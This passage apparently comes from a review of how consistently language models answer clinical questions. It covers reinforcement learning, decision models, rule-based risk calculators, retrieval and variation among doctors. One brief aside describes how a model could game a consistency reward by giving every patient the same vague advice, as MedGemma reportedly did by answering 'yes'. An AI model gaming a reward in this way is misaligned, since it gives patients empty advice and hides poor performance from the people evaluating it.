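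Training can make rare correct answers disappear. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an experiment in which training Qwen3-14B raised its success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

If a model names the right rare disease in 2% of its runs, it has a 73% chance of naming it at least once in 64 runs. If training cuts the 2% to 0.2%, that chance falls to 12%. A doctor who asks once would hardly notice, because she would almost never have seen the diagnosis anyway. But a team of specialists who sample many answers to find a diagnosis they missed would lose most of the benefit.

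Raising the temperature does not recover the correct answers a model loses during reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) raised the temperature of a trained model until its output was as unpredictable as the original model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the original when both had many attempts at each problem.

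The narrowing seems to begin early in an answer. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that training concentrated the probabilities of the first token. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes failing to start on a valid solution from starting on one and going wrong later, and its title places the narrowing at the start. In the pneumonia example, the model might always open by saying that the low oxygen reading is new, and so never consider a loose sensor.

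How much a model's range of solutions narrows depends on the task and the method. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), one measure of the diversity of correct solutions fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on school mathematics but only from 0.48 to 0.44 on olympiad problems. G. and Henderson tested a form of training that replays solutions, and it improved both accuracy and the number of different correct solutions. Reasoning can therefore improve without narrowing. Having several correct solutions is harmless when colouring a map, but a hospital may not want this diversity, because several defensible plans for the same patient are the inconsistency it is trying to remove.

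Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles. An exception is *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), which trained two small models on medical calculations, then gave each model's reasoning to five models and recorded how often they reached the same answer. For one of the trained models, agreement rose from 0.11 to 0.39, but the average accuracy of the answers barely changed, going from 0.30 to 0.29. For the other, agreement and accuracy both rose.

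Developers can also reward consistency directly. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards each answer for resembling the model's answers to paraphrases of the same question. The method measures similarity by shared words and short phrases, so it could overlook a single "not", like some of the automatic measures described earlier. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a reward for informative answers and a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Without them, a model could get a perfect consistency score by giving every patient the same vague advice, much as MedGemma did by answering "yes".

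### Restricting the answers

A fixed answer format limits the model to a list of options. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others. Suppose a model gives "admit" a probability of 0.45, "discharge" 0.30, and a request to repeat the oxygen reading 0.25. If the format allows only the first two, their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and the request is removed. The answers are easier to compare between runs, but the model is still nearly split between the two options. The doctor also no longer learns that a simple test might settle the question. Adding "repeat the reading" or "cannot tell" to the list would avoid this loss.

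Decision models, a newer kind of system, take a question with a list of options and return a choice, along with a probability for each option, without generating text. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) compared 13 decision models with 15 configurations of generative models on the 1,273 MedQA questions, this time with four options each. They ran each decision model three times and each generative configuration once. The table shows eight of the 28 models and configurations.

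| Configuration | Accuracy | Same answer in three runs | Cost per 1,000 questions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | | |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1% | 100% | $0.04 | 0.3 s |
| JEV 1.13 | 88.3% | 98.1% | $0.03 | 0.3 s |
| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 92.3% | $0.03 | 0.9 s |
| Clef Flash | 73.7% | 100% | $0.02 | 0.5 s |
| **Generative models** | | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 96.9% | not tested | $0.86 | 2.5 s |
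| GPT-6 Luna, low effort | 94.2% | not tested | $0.08 | 2.5 s |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning on | 94.5% | not tested | $6.71 | 44.3 s |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning off | 85.0% | not tested | $0.13 | 1.7 s |

Models that do not generate text can still change their answers between runs. Solar Decide changed its answer on 98 questions across three runs, although its accuracy stayed between 82.3% and 82.8%. Clef Flash gave the same answers every time, including 335 wrong ones. Because Freyer and colleagues did not repeat the generative runs or reword any questions, their results cannot show that decision models are more consistent than generative ones.

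The generative version of GPT-6 Luna got 65 more questions right than the decision version, but Freyer and colleagues caution that nobody outside the company knows whether the two share the same parameters. Kimi K2.5 allows a cleaner comparison because it is one model with its reasoning switched on or off. Without reasoning, it got 121 fewer questions right, or 9.5% of the exam, but it cost about a fiftieth as much. A hospital that must make thousands of simple checks an hour might accept the lower accuracy.

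The probabilities can vary even when the chosen answer doesn't. JEV gave its chosen answer exactly the same probability in all three runs on only 45% of the questions. Suppose a hospital accepts answers with a probability of at least 0.90 and sends the rest to a doctor. Freyer and colleagues note that an unchanged answer could get 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in the next, so a doctor would review it only after the first run.

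Decision models also require someone to list the options in advance. If the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, every answer the model can give is wrong. The developer of JEV advertises it as free from hallucinations, but means only that its output always fits the requested format.

### Letting a rule make the decision

Many clinical decisions already have a written rule. A language model can extract the facts the rule uses from the patient's notes, and ordinary software can then apply the rule. The same facts always produce the same decision, as with a dosing calculator.

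In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026), an emergency physician, tested this division of labour with six calculators, including the HEART score for patients with chest pain. It gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors and troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 or more high.

The model marks each fact as present, absent or unknown, and copies the words in the note that support it. The code rejects any fact whose supporting words do not appear in the note. It then calculates every score that is still possible given the unknown facts. If all these scores fall in the same risk category, the code reports that category. Otherwise, it prompts the doctor, one question at a time, for facts that could change the category.

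One example is a 58-year-old woman with chest pain. Her age gives her one point, and her normal ECG and unremarkable history give her none. Her troponin result is missing. The note rules out every risk factor except high blood pressure, which it doesn't mention. But it lists amlodipine, a drug usually taken for high blood pressure. The model might interpret this in three ways.

| High blood pressure | Possible scores | What the code does | Category if troponin is very high (2 points) |
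|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 2 to 4 | Asks for troponin | Moderate |
| Unknown | 1 to 4 | Asks for troponin, then about blood pressure if necessary | Low or moderate, depending on the doctor's reply |
| Absent | 1 to 3 | Reports low risk without asking anything | Low |

In each row, the code always gives the same output for the same input, but the patient's category depends on how the model read one word in her list of drugs. Marking the fact as unknown is the safest of the three readings, because it leads to a question instead of a guess. Vera Zúñiga found that Claude Haiku 4.5, used as the reader, wrongly marked an unmentioned fact as absent in about one in 45 cases.

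On 1,200 invented cases with a simulated doctor to answer questions, this rule-based system chose the right category 99.4% of the time and asked 0.92 questions per case. A version that treated missing facts as normal was right 91.2% of the time and placed 8.5% of patients in too low a category. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5, which could use the calculator but made its own decisions, was right 99.6% of the time. When the simulated doctor sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the agent's accuracy fell to 83.5% and the rule-based system's to 87.0%. The agent answered too early in 2.7% of those cases, which the rule-based system never did. On messier notes with a reliable simulated doctor, the agent was right 99.8% of the time and the rule-based system 98.6%.

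Moving the decision into code reduced accuracy little or not at all on these tasks, and its main benefit was to eliminate guessing. But the invented notes were unusually complete. Among 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to settle the category, and for the HEART score only 13% did. A hospital that used such a system would often have to supply the missing information.

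Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, applied the approach to lung cancer treatment guidelines. A program or a small language model had to choose which of nine guideline scenarios fitted each patient. Both received the same facts, including the correct cancer stage. Each "plus" row in the table adds to the row above it.

| How the scenario was chosen | Exact scenario | Right broad group |
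|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| Plus the guideline's own entry rules | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| Plus a chain of thought | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| Plus nine worked examples | 35.4% | 93.3% |
| Plus a vote of five answers | 36.1% | 93.3% |
| Model restricted to valid answers, no chain of thought | 12.0% | 51.7% |
| Rules in code | 79.9% | 94.2% |

With a chain of thought, the model found the right broad group as often as the code did, but it often chose the wrong scenario within the group. Voting hardly helped. Restricting the output and removing the reasoning together gave the worst result, which suggests that restricting the format does not replace working through the case.

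The gap may be much smaller for stronger models, since Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the agent in Vera Zúñiga's test applied simpler rules almost perfectly. Lu and colleagues took the reference answers from doctors' treatment plans, so for some of the 20% of patients on whom the code disagreed with those answers, the doctor may have had good reason to depart from the guideline.

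The code's advantage depended on the facts it received. It chose the exact scenario in 67.0% of cases when the model extracted those facts from the records, but in 24.7% when it applied the same rules to only a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage.

### How repeatable extraction is

Few studies of such systems repeat the extraction step, but other work shows that its output can vary. In *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports*, a second run on the same documents changed the meaning of 14 of 840 extracted values (1.7%). The documents were reports on the value of medicines, not patients' notes. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* tested older models on published research. Between sessions, 76% of background facts matched with ChatGPT-4o and 91% with Gemini 1.5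 Pro. For study results, which are harder to extract, the rates ranged from 45% to 66%.

Even a small chance of each fact changing between runs adds up when a rule needs many facts. In Vera Zúñiga's system, the HEART score has eleven inputs. If each had a 1.7% chance of changing in a second run, independently of the others, at least one would change for 17% of patients. Most of those changes would not move the patient into another category. A hospital could compare the two sets of facts automatically, which is easier than comparing two pages of free-text reasoning, and ask a nurse to check only the differences.

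Extraction can also produce stable errors, which such a comparison would miss. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, a Claude Sonnet model missed 1.9% of the identifying details in a set of clinical notes, and that share hardly changed over five runs.

Rules also fail on patients they do not cover. A tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, can cause chest pain with a normal ECG and normal troponin. The HEART score estimates the risk of heart attacks and similar events, and such a patient could be scored as low risk every time. A doctor might suspect the tear because the patient said the pain ripped through to her back. A language model reading the whole note might also flag this, but a model that only fills in the score's eleven inputs has nowhere to record the remark.

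### Supplying the guideline

A less restrictive remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model still makes the decision, but it draws on the same source each time instead of on whatever it retained from training. A hospital can update the source without retraining the model.

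In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about the German guideline for mouth cancer, with and without passages from the guideline. An automated judge that did not know which answers had used the guideline found fabricated or contradicted statements in 42% of answers without it and 4% with it. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The gain was large for the three weaker models and small or uncertain for DeepSeek and GPT-5.

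Other comparisons also suggest that retrieval helps weaker models more. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, retrieval made every model more accurate at finding medication problems except the strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. In one of the tumour-board studies that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed, adding guideline text raised Claude 2's accuracy on breast cancer from 86% to 89%. But Lu and colleagues found that retrieval lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about guidelines from 69% to 52%.

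These studies measured accuracy, and a more accurate model is not necessarily more consistent. In the radiology experiment by Wind and colleagues, filling the prompt with retrieved text made answers less stable, while a well-organised report made them more stable. Retrieval therefore seems to make answers more stable only if it finds the right passages and presents them clearly.

When a model answers from retrieved passages, the earlier conversation can affect which passages the search returns. In *RAG in clinical practice*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini the same question about blood-thinning drugs after heart surgery 100 times, with passages retrieved from a European guideline. A stronger model judged that 5% of the answers contained claims the passages did not support. When ten other questions and answers preceded the question, the figure was 40%. The search had used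 the whole conversation, so it returned passages about a different procedure.

The 40% overstates the danger to patients. The judge compared answers with the retrieved passages, so a correct statement from the model's own knowledge counted as unsupported if the search had missed the relevant page. In Jung and colleagues' published example, the answers with and without the earlier conversation both recommend the same dose of lifelong aspirin. The judge objected to how strong the later answer said the evidence was for adding a second drug. The experiment also used only one question. Even so, a clinician who had received ten well-supported answers would have no warning that the next was less reliable. Searching with only the latest question, as Jung and colleagues recommend, should remove much of the problem.

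A guideline can settle a question only if it contains the answer. In the transfusion case described earlier, the doctors disagree about how much weight to give the man's heart failure. The usual haemoglobin threshold does not specify this, so giving it to every model would not settle the question.

### Which costs are unavoidable

| Remedy | What it holds constant | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
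| Temperature zero with fixed-order arithmetic | The choice of each token for identical text | Identical replies on an unchanged system | 4% to 17% more time in the fastest design; hides near-ties |
| Voting | Nothing in the model | More repeatable answers | Several runs per case; can entrench a wrong answer |
| Training on paraphrases | The probabilities for different wordings | Changed answers fell from 14.6% to 4.4% | Needs known answers; accuracy fell by 2 points on one set and rose by 3 on another |
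| Reinforcement learning | The solutions the model favours | Less varied answers at every level of difficulty | Loses rare correct answers and can create stable errors, though replay can limit the narrowing |
| Decision models | The list of options | Same answer in three runs on 92% to 100% of questions | Lower accuracy than the best generative models; no answers outside the list |
| Rules in code | The decision for a given set of facts | Identical facts always give the same decision | Depends on extraction; ignores facts outside the rule |
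| Retrieval | The source text, if the search works | Fabricated or contradicted statements fell from 42% to 4% | The search can return the wrong passages |

Most of these drawbacks depend on the method and may shrink. Fixed-order arithmetic has already become much faster, and a better search would make retrieval more dependable. The evidence does not show that training a model to ignore wording must make it less accurate.

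A fixed list of facts has a different kind of drawback, which follows from its design. A rule that uses only eleven facts must treat any two patients with the same eleven facts alike, however much they differ in other ways. This makes the rule consistent, but it also means the rule cannot respond to a symptom that isn't on the list, such as pain that rips through to the back. Adding a twelfth fact helps only with a problem that someone has foreseen. A hospital could recover some flexibility by asking a language model to look for patients whom the rule does not fit, but the model might flag the same patient in one run and not in the next.

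## How much doctors themselves vary

Doctors also give different answers to the same case. A doctor may judge it differently the second time, which corresponds to a model's repeatability, or may disagree with another doctor, which is more like a difference between two models. The fairer comparison for repeated runs of one model is with repeated judgments by one doctor. That comparison is harder to make because researchers have to give the doctor time to forget the cases before showing them again.

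### One doctor, two readings

In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) asked 187 US pathologists to diagnose skin biopsies that might show melanoma. Each examined 48 glass slides. At least eight months later, 118 of them examined all or most of the same slides again in a different order, without being told they had seen them before.

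The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes, each with its own suggested treatment. The table shows how often a second reading put a slide in the same class as the first.

| Class at first reading | Suggested treatment | Same pathologist again | Another pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | None | 77% | 71% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | Remove with a margin under 5 mm | 35% | 25% |
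| III: severely abnormal mole, or melanoma in the top layer only | Margin of 5 mm to 1 cm | 60% | 45% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | Margin of at least 1 cm | 63% | 46% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | As for IV, possibly with further treatment | 83% | 77% |
| All slides | | 67% | 55% |

Two pathologists disagreed on 45% of slides, and one pathologist's two readings of the same slide differed 33% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between doctors may therefore come from each doctor's own inconsistency.

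These slides were much harder than a normal workload. Only 10% were class I by the reference diagnosis, compared with about 83% in practice. Elmore and colleagues estimate that a panel of three experts would confirm 83% of everyday diagnoses. Pathologists rarely switched between the two extremes, class I and class V, doing so in only 31 of 5,112 repeat readings.

Radiologists and emergency staff show the same kind of variation. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists read 65 lung scans twice, and each disagreed with their own first reading on 11 to 21 of them. *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* tested junior doctors and senior medical students on written emergency cases. When they rated a case again, they chose the same level of urgency 74% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Agreement between raters was fair, with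 a kappa of 0.29 for the doctors and 0.28 for the students.

Doctors answer more consistently when the question is narrower. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a course estimated how much of the protein PD-L1 tumour samples contained. On the second day, 95.9% of their scores fell on the same side of a 1% cut-off as on the first, and 91.4% on the same side of a 50% cut-off. Their scores may also have been more consistent because they had little time to forget the samples.

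### Different doctors, one case

In the English breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, compared the two readings for 401,682 women, using only cases where neither reader knew the other's decision. The readers agreed on whether to recall the woman for more tests in 93.6% of first screenings and 97.2% of later ones.

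Those figures are high mainly because most mammograms are plainly normal. At later screenings, the two readers disagreed about 8,720 (54%) of the 16,208 women whom at least one of them wanted to recall. Kappa falls when one answer is rare, so it was 0.62 for both first and later screenings, even though recalls were rarer and readers agreed more often at the later ones. Quinn and colleagues therefore advise against using kappa for screening.

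The screening programme is designed to account for this variation. It uses a second reader, who would add little if everyone made the same mistakes, and sends disagreements to arbitration. The two readers disagreed about roughly one in ten of the women who turned out to have cancer by the next screening.

Experts disagree too. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, showed 792 suspicious skin lesions to eight specialists. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet become invasive. For 72 lesions, fewer than five specialists agreed on a diagnosis, so the most experienced specialist decided which diagnosis would count as correct. Researchers who test an AI system on those 72 lesions are therefore measuring its agreement with one person.

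Small differences matter most near a threshold. In *The clinical impact of observer variability in lung nodule classification in children* (Brok, Shelmerdine and colleagues, 2022), five radiologists examined chest scans of 15 children with Wilms tumour, a kidney cancer, and examined them again six months later. Under the treatment protocol, a lung nodule of 3 mm or more counts as a sign that the cancer has spread, and the child gets a third chemotherapy drug and possibly radiotherapy. All five radiologists found 21 of the nodules both times. One radiologist's two measurements would have led to different treatment for two of these nodules, and two other radiologists' measurements would have done so for one nodule each. Differences between radiologists would have changed the treatment for three of the 21.

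Brok and colleagues then simulated the effect on a larger group. Radiologists would measure 17% of nodules that were actually 3 mm or larger as under 3 mm, and 21% of nodules that were actually under 3 mm as 3 mm or larger. Brok and colleagues added these percentages and concluded that 38% of children with a nodule would get the wrong treatment. But each percentage applies to a separate group of children, so the overall rate must be between 17% and 21%.

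Clearer rules reduce variation in people, as they do in software. In *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, Elmore, Elder and colleagues (2018) reclassified the biopsy study's readings of invasive melanomas under revised rules, which dropped a feature that pathologists find hard to judge. Agreement between pathologists on the thinnest melanomas rose from 41% to 51%. Agreement between one pathologist's two readings rose from 59% to 64%.

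Nurses who follow a detailed triage protocol also agree fairly well. In *A reliability study of the rapid emergency triage and treatment system* (Henning, Lydersen and Døllner, 2016), two nurses assessed each child at the same time, and they chose the same level of urgency for 133 of 180 children. The paper also reports that nurses stayed consistent over nine months, but it tested only whether their average rating had changed, and changes in opposite directions would cancel out. *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, a test of ten nurses in Saudi Arabia, did compare repeated ratings of the same cases and found a kappa of 0.87.

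None of these studies gave the same cases to doctors and language models, so they cannot show which is more consistent. They show that perfect repeatability is a stricter standard than doctors are held to.

### Fifty dilemmas

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* compares models with doctors on cases where the disagreement is about values, rather than about facts such as whether a skin lesion is dangerous. Its test, VALUEPRISM, consists of 50 dilemmas, each with two options that a doctor could defend. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. Her parents want every treatment, several clinicians think that continuing is disproportionate, and the law allows either intensive care or comfort care.

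GPT-5.2 drafted 110 candidate cases. Physicians rejected 60, often because medical evidence settled the question, and edited about half of those they kept. Doctors should therefore be expected to disagree on these cases, which are not a sample of ordinary medicine.

The researchers gave each case ten times to each of 12 models at temperature 1, and once to each of 25 US physicians. For 11 of the models, the median entropy across the 50 cases was zero. The physicians' median was 0.855 bits, the entropy of an 18-to-7 split. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.244. If both options were equally popular overall, that kappa would mean two physicians agree on about 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

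The models' answers varied on some cases, but not reliably on the ones that divided the physicians. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' entropy averaged −0.005 across the models and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A hospital that used disagreement between a model's runs to choose cases for a doctor to review would therefore miss many of these dilemmas, because a model can give ten identical answers to a case on which doctors disagree.

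The entropy of 0 measures variation within one model and the 0.855 measures variation between physicians, so the two figures do not show that a model is more consistent than a doctor. Each physician answered only once, and might also have given the same answer every time. The 25 physicians are better compared with the group of 12 models, which did differ from one another.

To compare their priorities, the researchers used four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to everyone). They labelled each option +1 if it promotes a principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 otherwise. If Δ_v is the first option's label for principle v minus the second's, and p is the share of answers that choose the first option, then

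log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ_v w_v Δ_v

The weights w_v are those that best fit the 50 decisions. A softmax then converts them into shares. The table gives the results for the pooled physicians and four of the models.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% |
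| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |

Eight of the 12 models differed from the pooled physicians no more than most individual physicians did, and the models varied among themselves about as much as the physicians did. But every model gave autonomy less weight than most physicians did. Gemini 3 Pro gave it the most weight of any model, and 17 of the 25 physicians gave it more. Asking a second model would therefore not make up for this shared tendency.

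These profiles are rough estimates. When physicians relabelled the options, the highest-ranked principle changed for 6 of the 12 models. The physicians were also volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, so other doctors might weigh the principles differently.

A profile can also change when a developer updates a model. In July 2026 the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the same answer in at least nine of ten runs on 46 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2. Its usual recommendation differed from the older model's on six cases, so a patient could have received opposite advice before and after the update, even though each version was highly consistent.

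### Whether a judgement call should always get the same answer

When a question has only one right answer, variation means that at least one answer is wrong, as when two readings of a mammogram disagree about whether a woman has cancer. On a judgement call, both answers may be defensible. Making a model choose the same one every time then settles a disagreement rather than correcting a mistake, usually without telling the patient that there was a disagreement.

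Parents who dislike one doctor's advice about their baby can ask another doctor, who may have different priorities. If both doctors rely on the same model, the second opinion may repeat the first. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* calls this a deployment monoculture, in which many different models exist but each patient encounters only the one that the hospital or app has chosen. GPT-5.2's low weight on autonomy would then affect everyone it advised.

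A model could avoid this by adapting to each patient's priorities, but the models tested did so only partly. In the reversal test described earlier, the three models departed from their usual answer in 23% of runs, compared with 3% when nothing had changed and less than 9% after paraphrasing. Keeping the same answer may sometimes be right, because a patient's wishes are not the only consideration, but a rate this low makes it hard to assume that the advice reflects the patient's priorities.

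There is still a good case for consistency. Two families in the same position should not get different advice because the software randomly picked a different token, as could happen with GPT-o1, whose answers split three to two on whether to restart a blood thinner. Random answers also do not show families that doctors disagree, because each family sees only one answer.

Suppose 100 patients have identical medical facts, and option A suits the priorities of 72 of them while option B suits the other 28. A model that always recommends A gives suitable advice to 72. A model that imitates the split, recommending A at random 72% of the time, gives suitable advice to about 60 (0.72 × 72 + 0.28 × 28). Its one advantage is that about eight of the 28 patients suited to B now get suitable advice, but about 20 of the 72 suited to A no longer do. Asking patients about their priorities could in principle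 give suitable advice to all 100.

The spread of doctors' opinions may also be a poor target for a model to copy. The VALUEPRISM paper cites a finding by Cutler and colleagues that physicians' beliefs about treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did. If that finding is right, some of the variation between doctors has little to do with what their patients want, and a model that copied the variation would have the same fault.

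The principle of treating like patients alike still holds despite these objections, but two patients with the same scan and different wishes are not alike. A model should give both the same account of the evidence, though it may need to give them different recommendations. It should not give different recommendations to patients whose medical facts and priorities are the same.

### Reporting that the choice is open

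A model could also report in every run that doctors disagree about a case and explain what the choice depends on. For the baby on the ventilator, it would describe both courses as accepted, with the choice depending on how her parents weigh the chance of survival against severe disability and further painful treatment. The decision would stay with the family and their doctors.

Elmore and colleagues similarly recommend that skin biopsy reports include a standard statement that these lesions are hard to interpret and that pathologists differ, especially on the middle diagnostic classes. They cite a study in which doctors prescribed fewer narcotics when they received comparable statements with spine scans.

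The VALUEPRISM researchers scored each written answer on whether it mentioned the principles on both sides of the dilemma, and the average was 0.86 out of 1. The models then nearly always chose a side. The original prompt told them to, but when the researchers removed that instruction and retested ten models, 99% of replies still recommended one of the two options.

That 99% probably overstates how firmly the models chose. The new prompt still presented two options and cast the model as an experienced physician giving advice. The program that classified the replies was also instructed to count a tentative preference as a choice, so a reply that called both options reasonable but leaned slightly towards comfort care would have counted as a recommendation for comfort care. The test therefore does not show how often models tell patients that a choice is open, which the models were not instructed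 to do.

Mentioning autonomy is also easier than identifying which of the patient's wishes would change the recommendation. A model would have to recognise the cases that divide doctors, and its own variation between runs does not identify them. It would also have to avoid calling every case open, which would be as unhelpful as never answering. Researchers could test this with the VALUEPRISM cases, because more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option on 26 of them but not on the other 24.

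Vera Zúñiga's rule-based calculators prompt the doctor only for missing facts that could change the risk category. A language model might similarly work out its recommendation under several sets of priorities, and ask the patient only if the recommendation changed. The model would need to adopt different priorities on request, and *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* cites evidence that current models do this only to a limited extent.

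## What the trade-off means for use in patient care

A hospital could avoid inconsistent advice from language models by keeping them out of clinical decisions and relying on doctors and fixed rules. But it would also lose any diagnoses that the models would find and its doctors would miss. A Microsoft study in *Science* in October 2026 gives some idea of how many such diagnoses there might be.

### The case for using generative models

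Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) tested the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a program that makes a language model work through a case in steps, only on simulated cases. The paper reports that MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

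*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. The diagnosing model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests, the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to needless expense, and the fifth checks for errors. The panel then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

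In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. A rule with a fixed list of inputs could have done the same only if hand sanitizer had been on the list.

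On 100 very hard cases, the *Science* figures amount to 47 more correct diagnoses than the generalists made. A large hospital would gain less, because specialists usually handle such patients, and the comparison left them out, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes. The doctors' score also depended on the test conditions and was only 22% without reference materials, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. In the emergency cases, which are a better guide to ordinary care, the system made 33 more correct diagnoses per 100.

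Nori and colleagues report accuracy and the cost of tests, but not how often two runs on the same patient reached the same diagnosis. Their results suggest that the runs differed. In one version, several panels worked independently and another panel chose the final diagnosis. This raised accuracy from 81.9% to 85.5% and the average cost per case from $4,735 to $7,184. The researchers allowed for duplicate tests when they added up the costs, so much of the increase probably came from panels ordering different tests for the same patient. In a hospital, this variation would affect the patient even before a diagnosis, since one run might order a biopsy that another would not.

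Repeatability would be hard to measure on these cases because the simulated patient can change too. When someone orders a test that isn't in the case file, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. In one published example, the panel's leading diagnosis changed after a blood test with a generated result. A second run might order a different test, or get a different result from the same one. The gatekeeper also has access to the true diagnosis and generates results consistent with the case, which may help a run recover from a wrong diagnosis, whereas a real test result can be misleading.

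Even large variation between runs would not by itself rule the system out. If it had an 83% chance of being right on every hard case, exactly one of two runs would be right in 28% of cases (2 × 0.83 × 0.17). A patient whose only alternative was a generalist with a 36% chance of being right would still be better off with a single run. The stronger objections concern what the simulations left out. The hard cases included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds diseases that aren't there. The simulations also did not establish any effect on patients' health (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

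### Strong at the end of a case, weak at the start

Models without such a panel do worse when little is known about the patient. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 vignettes that revealed each case in stages. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. Often, more than 80% of these lists were not fully correct.

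That figure makes the models look worse than they are, because a list got full credit only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time would produce a perfect list only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Differential diagnosis still scored about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis in a statistical model of the scores, which is a large gap. Rao and colleagues also left the optional reasoning settings off, so some of the models can probably do better.

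Each model answered every vignette three times, and the researchers conclude from the small standard errors, at most 0.02, that performance was consistent. But these errors can't show whether a model gave the same answers each time, because its average score can stay stable while individual answers change. The 16,254 responses amount to 258 per model per run. If every answer were an independent draw with an 85% chance of being right, the average over three runs would have a standard error of about 0.013, which is below the reported maximum.

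Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on a single answer too early, where a doctor would keep several possibilities open. This can lead a model to give the same wrong answer repeatedly. MAI-DxO's panel is designed to counter this by keeping a running list of three diagnoses and having one member argue against the leading one. It is not known whether the panel's lists are any better, because Microsoft's test scored only the final diagnosis.

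The researchers recommend using current models only under a clinician's supervision and for tasks with little uncertainty. Supervision is sensible, but fixed rules already handle many of these tasks, so limiting models to them would give up much of the models' advantage. A doctor could instead write her own list of possible diagnoses, then check the model's list for any she missed. If a second run produced a different list, she would have more suggestions to consider, and no patient's treatment would change just because the lists differed.

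### What patients write

People who consult a chatbot at home have no doctor to notice an omission. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to act out medical scenarios. The participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling a family doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked.

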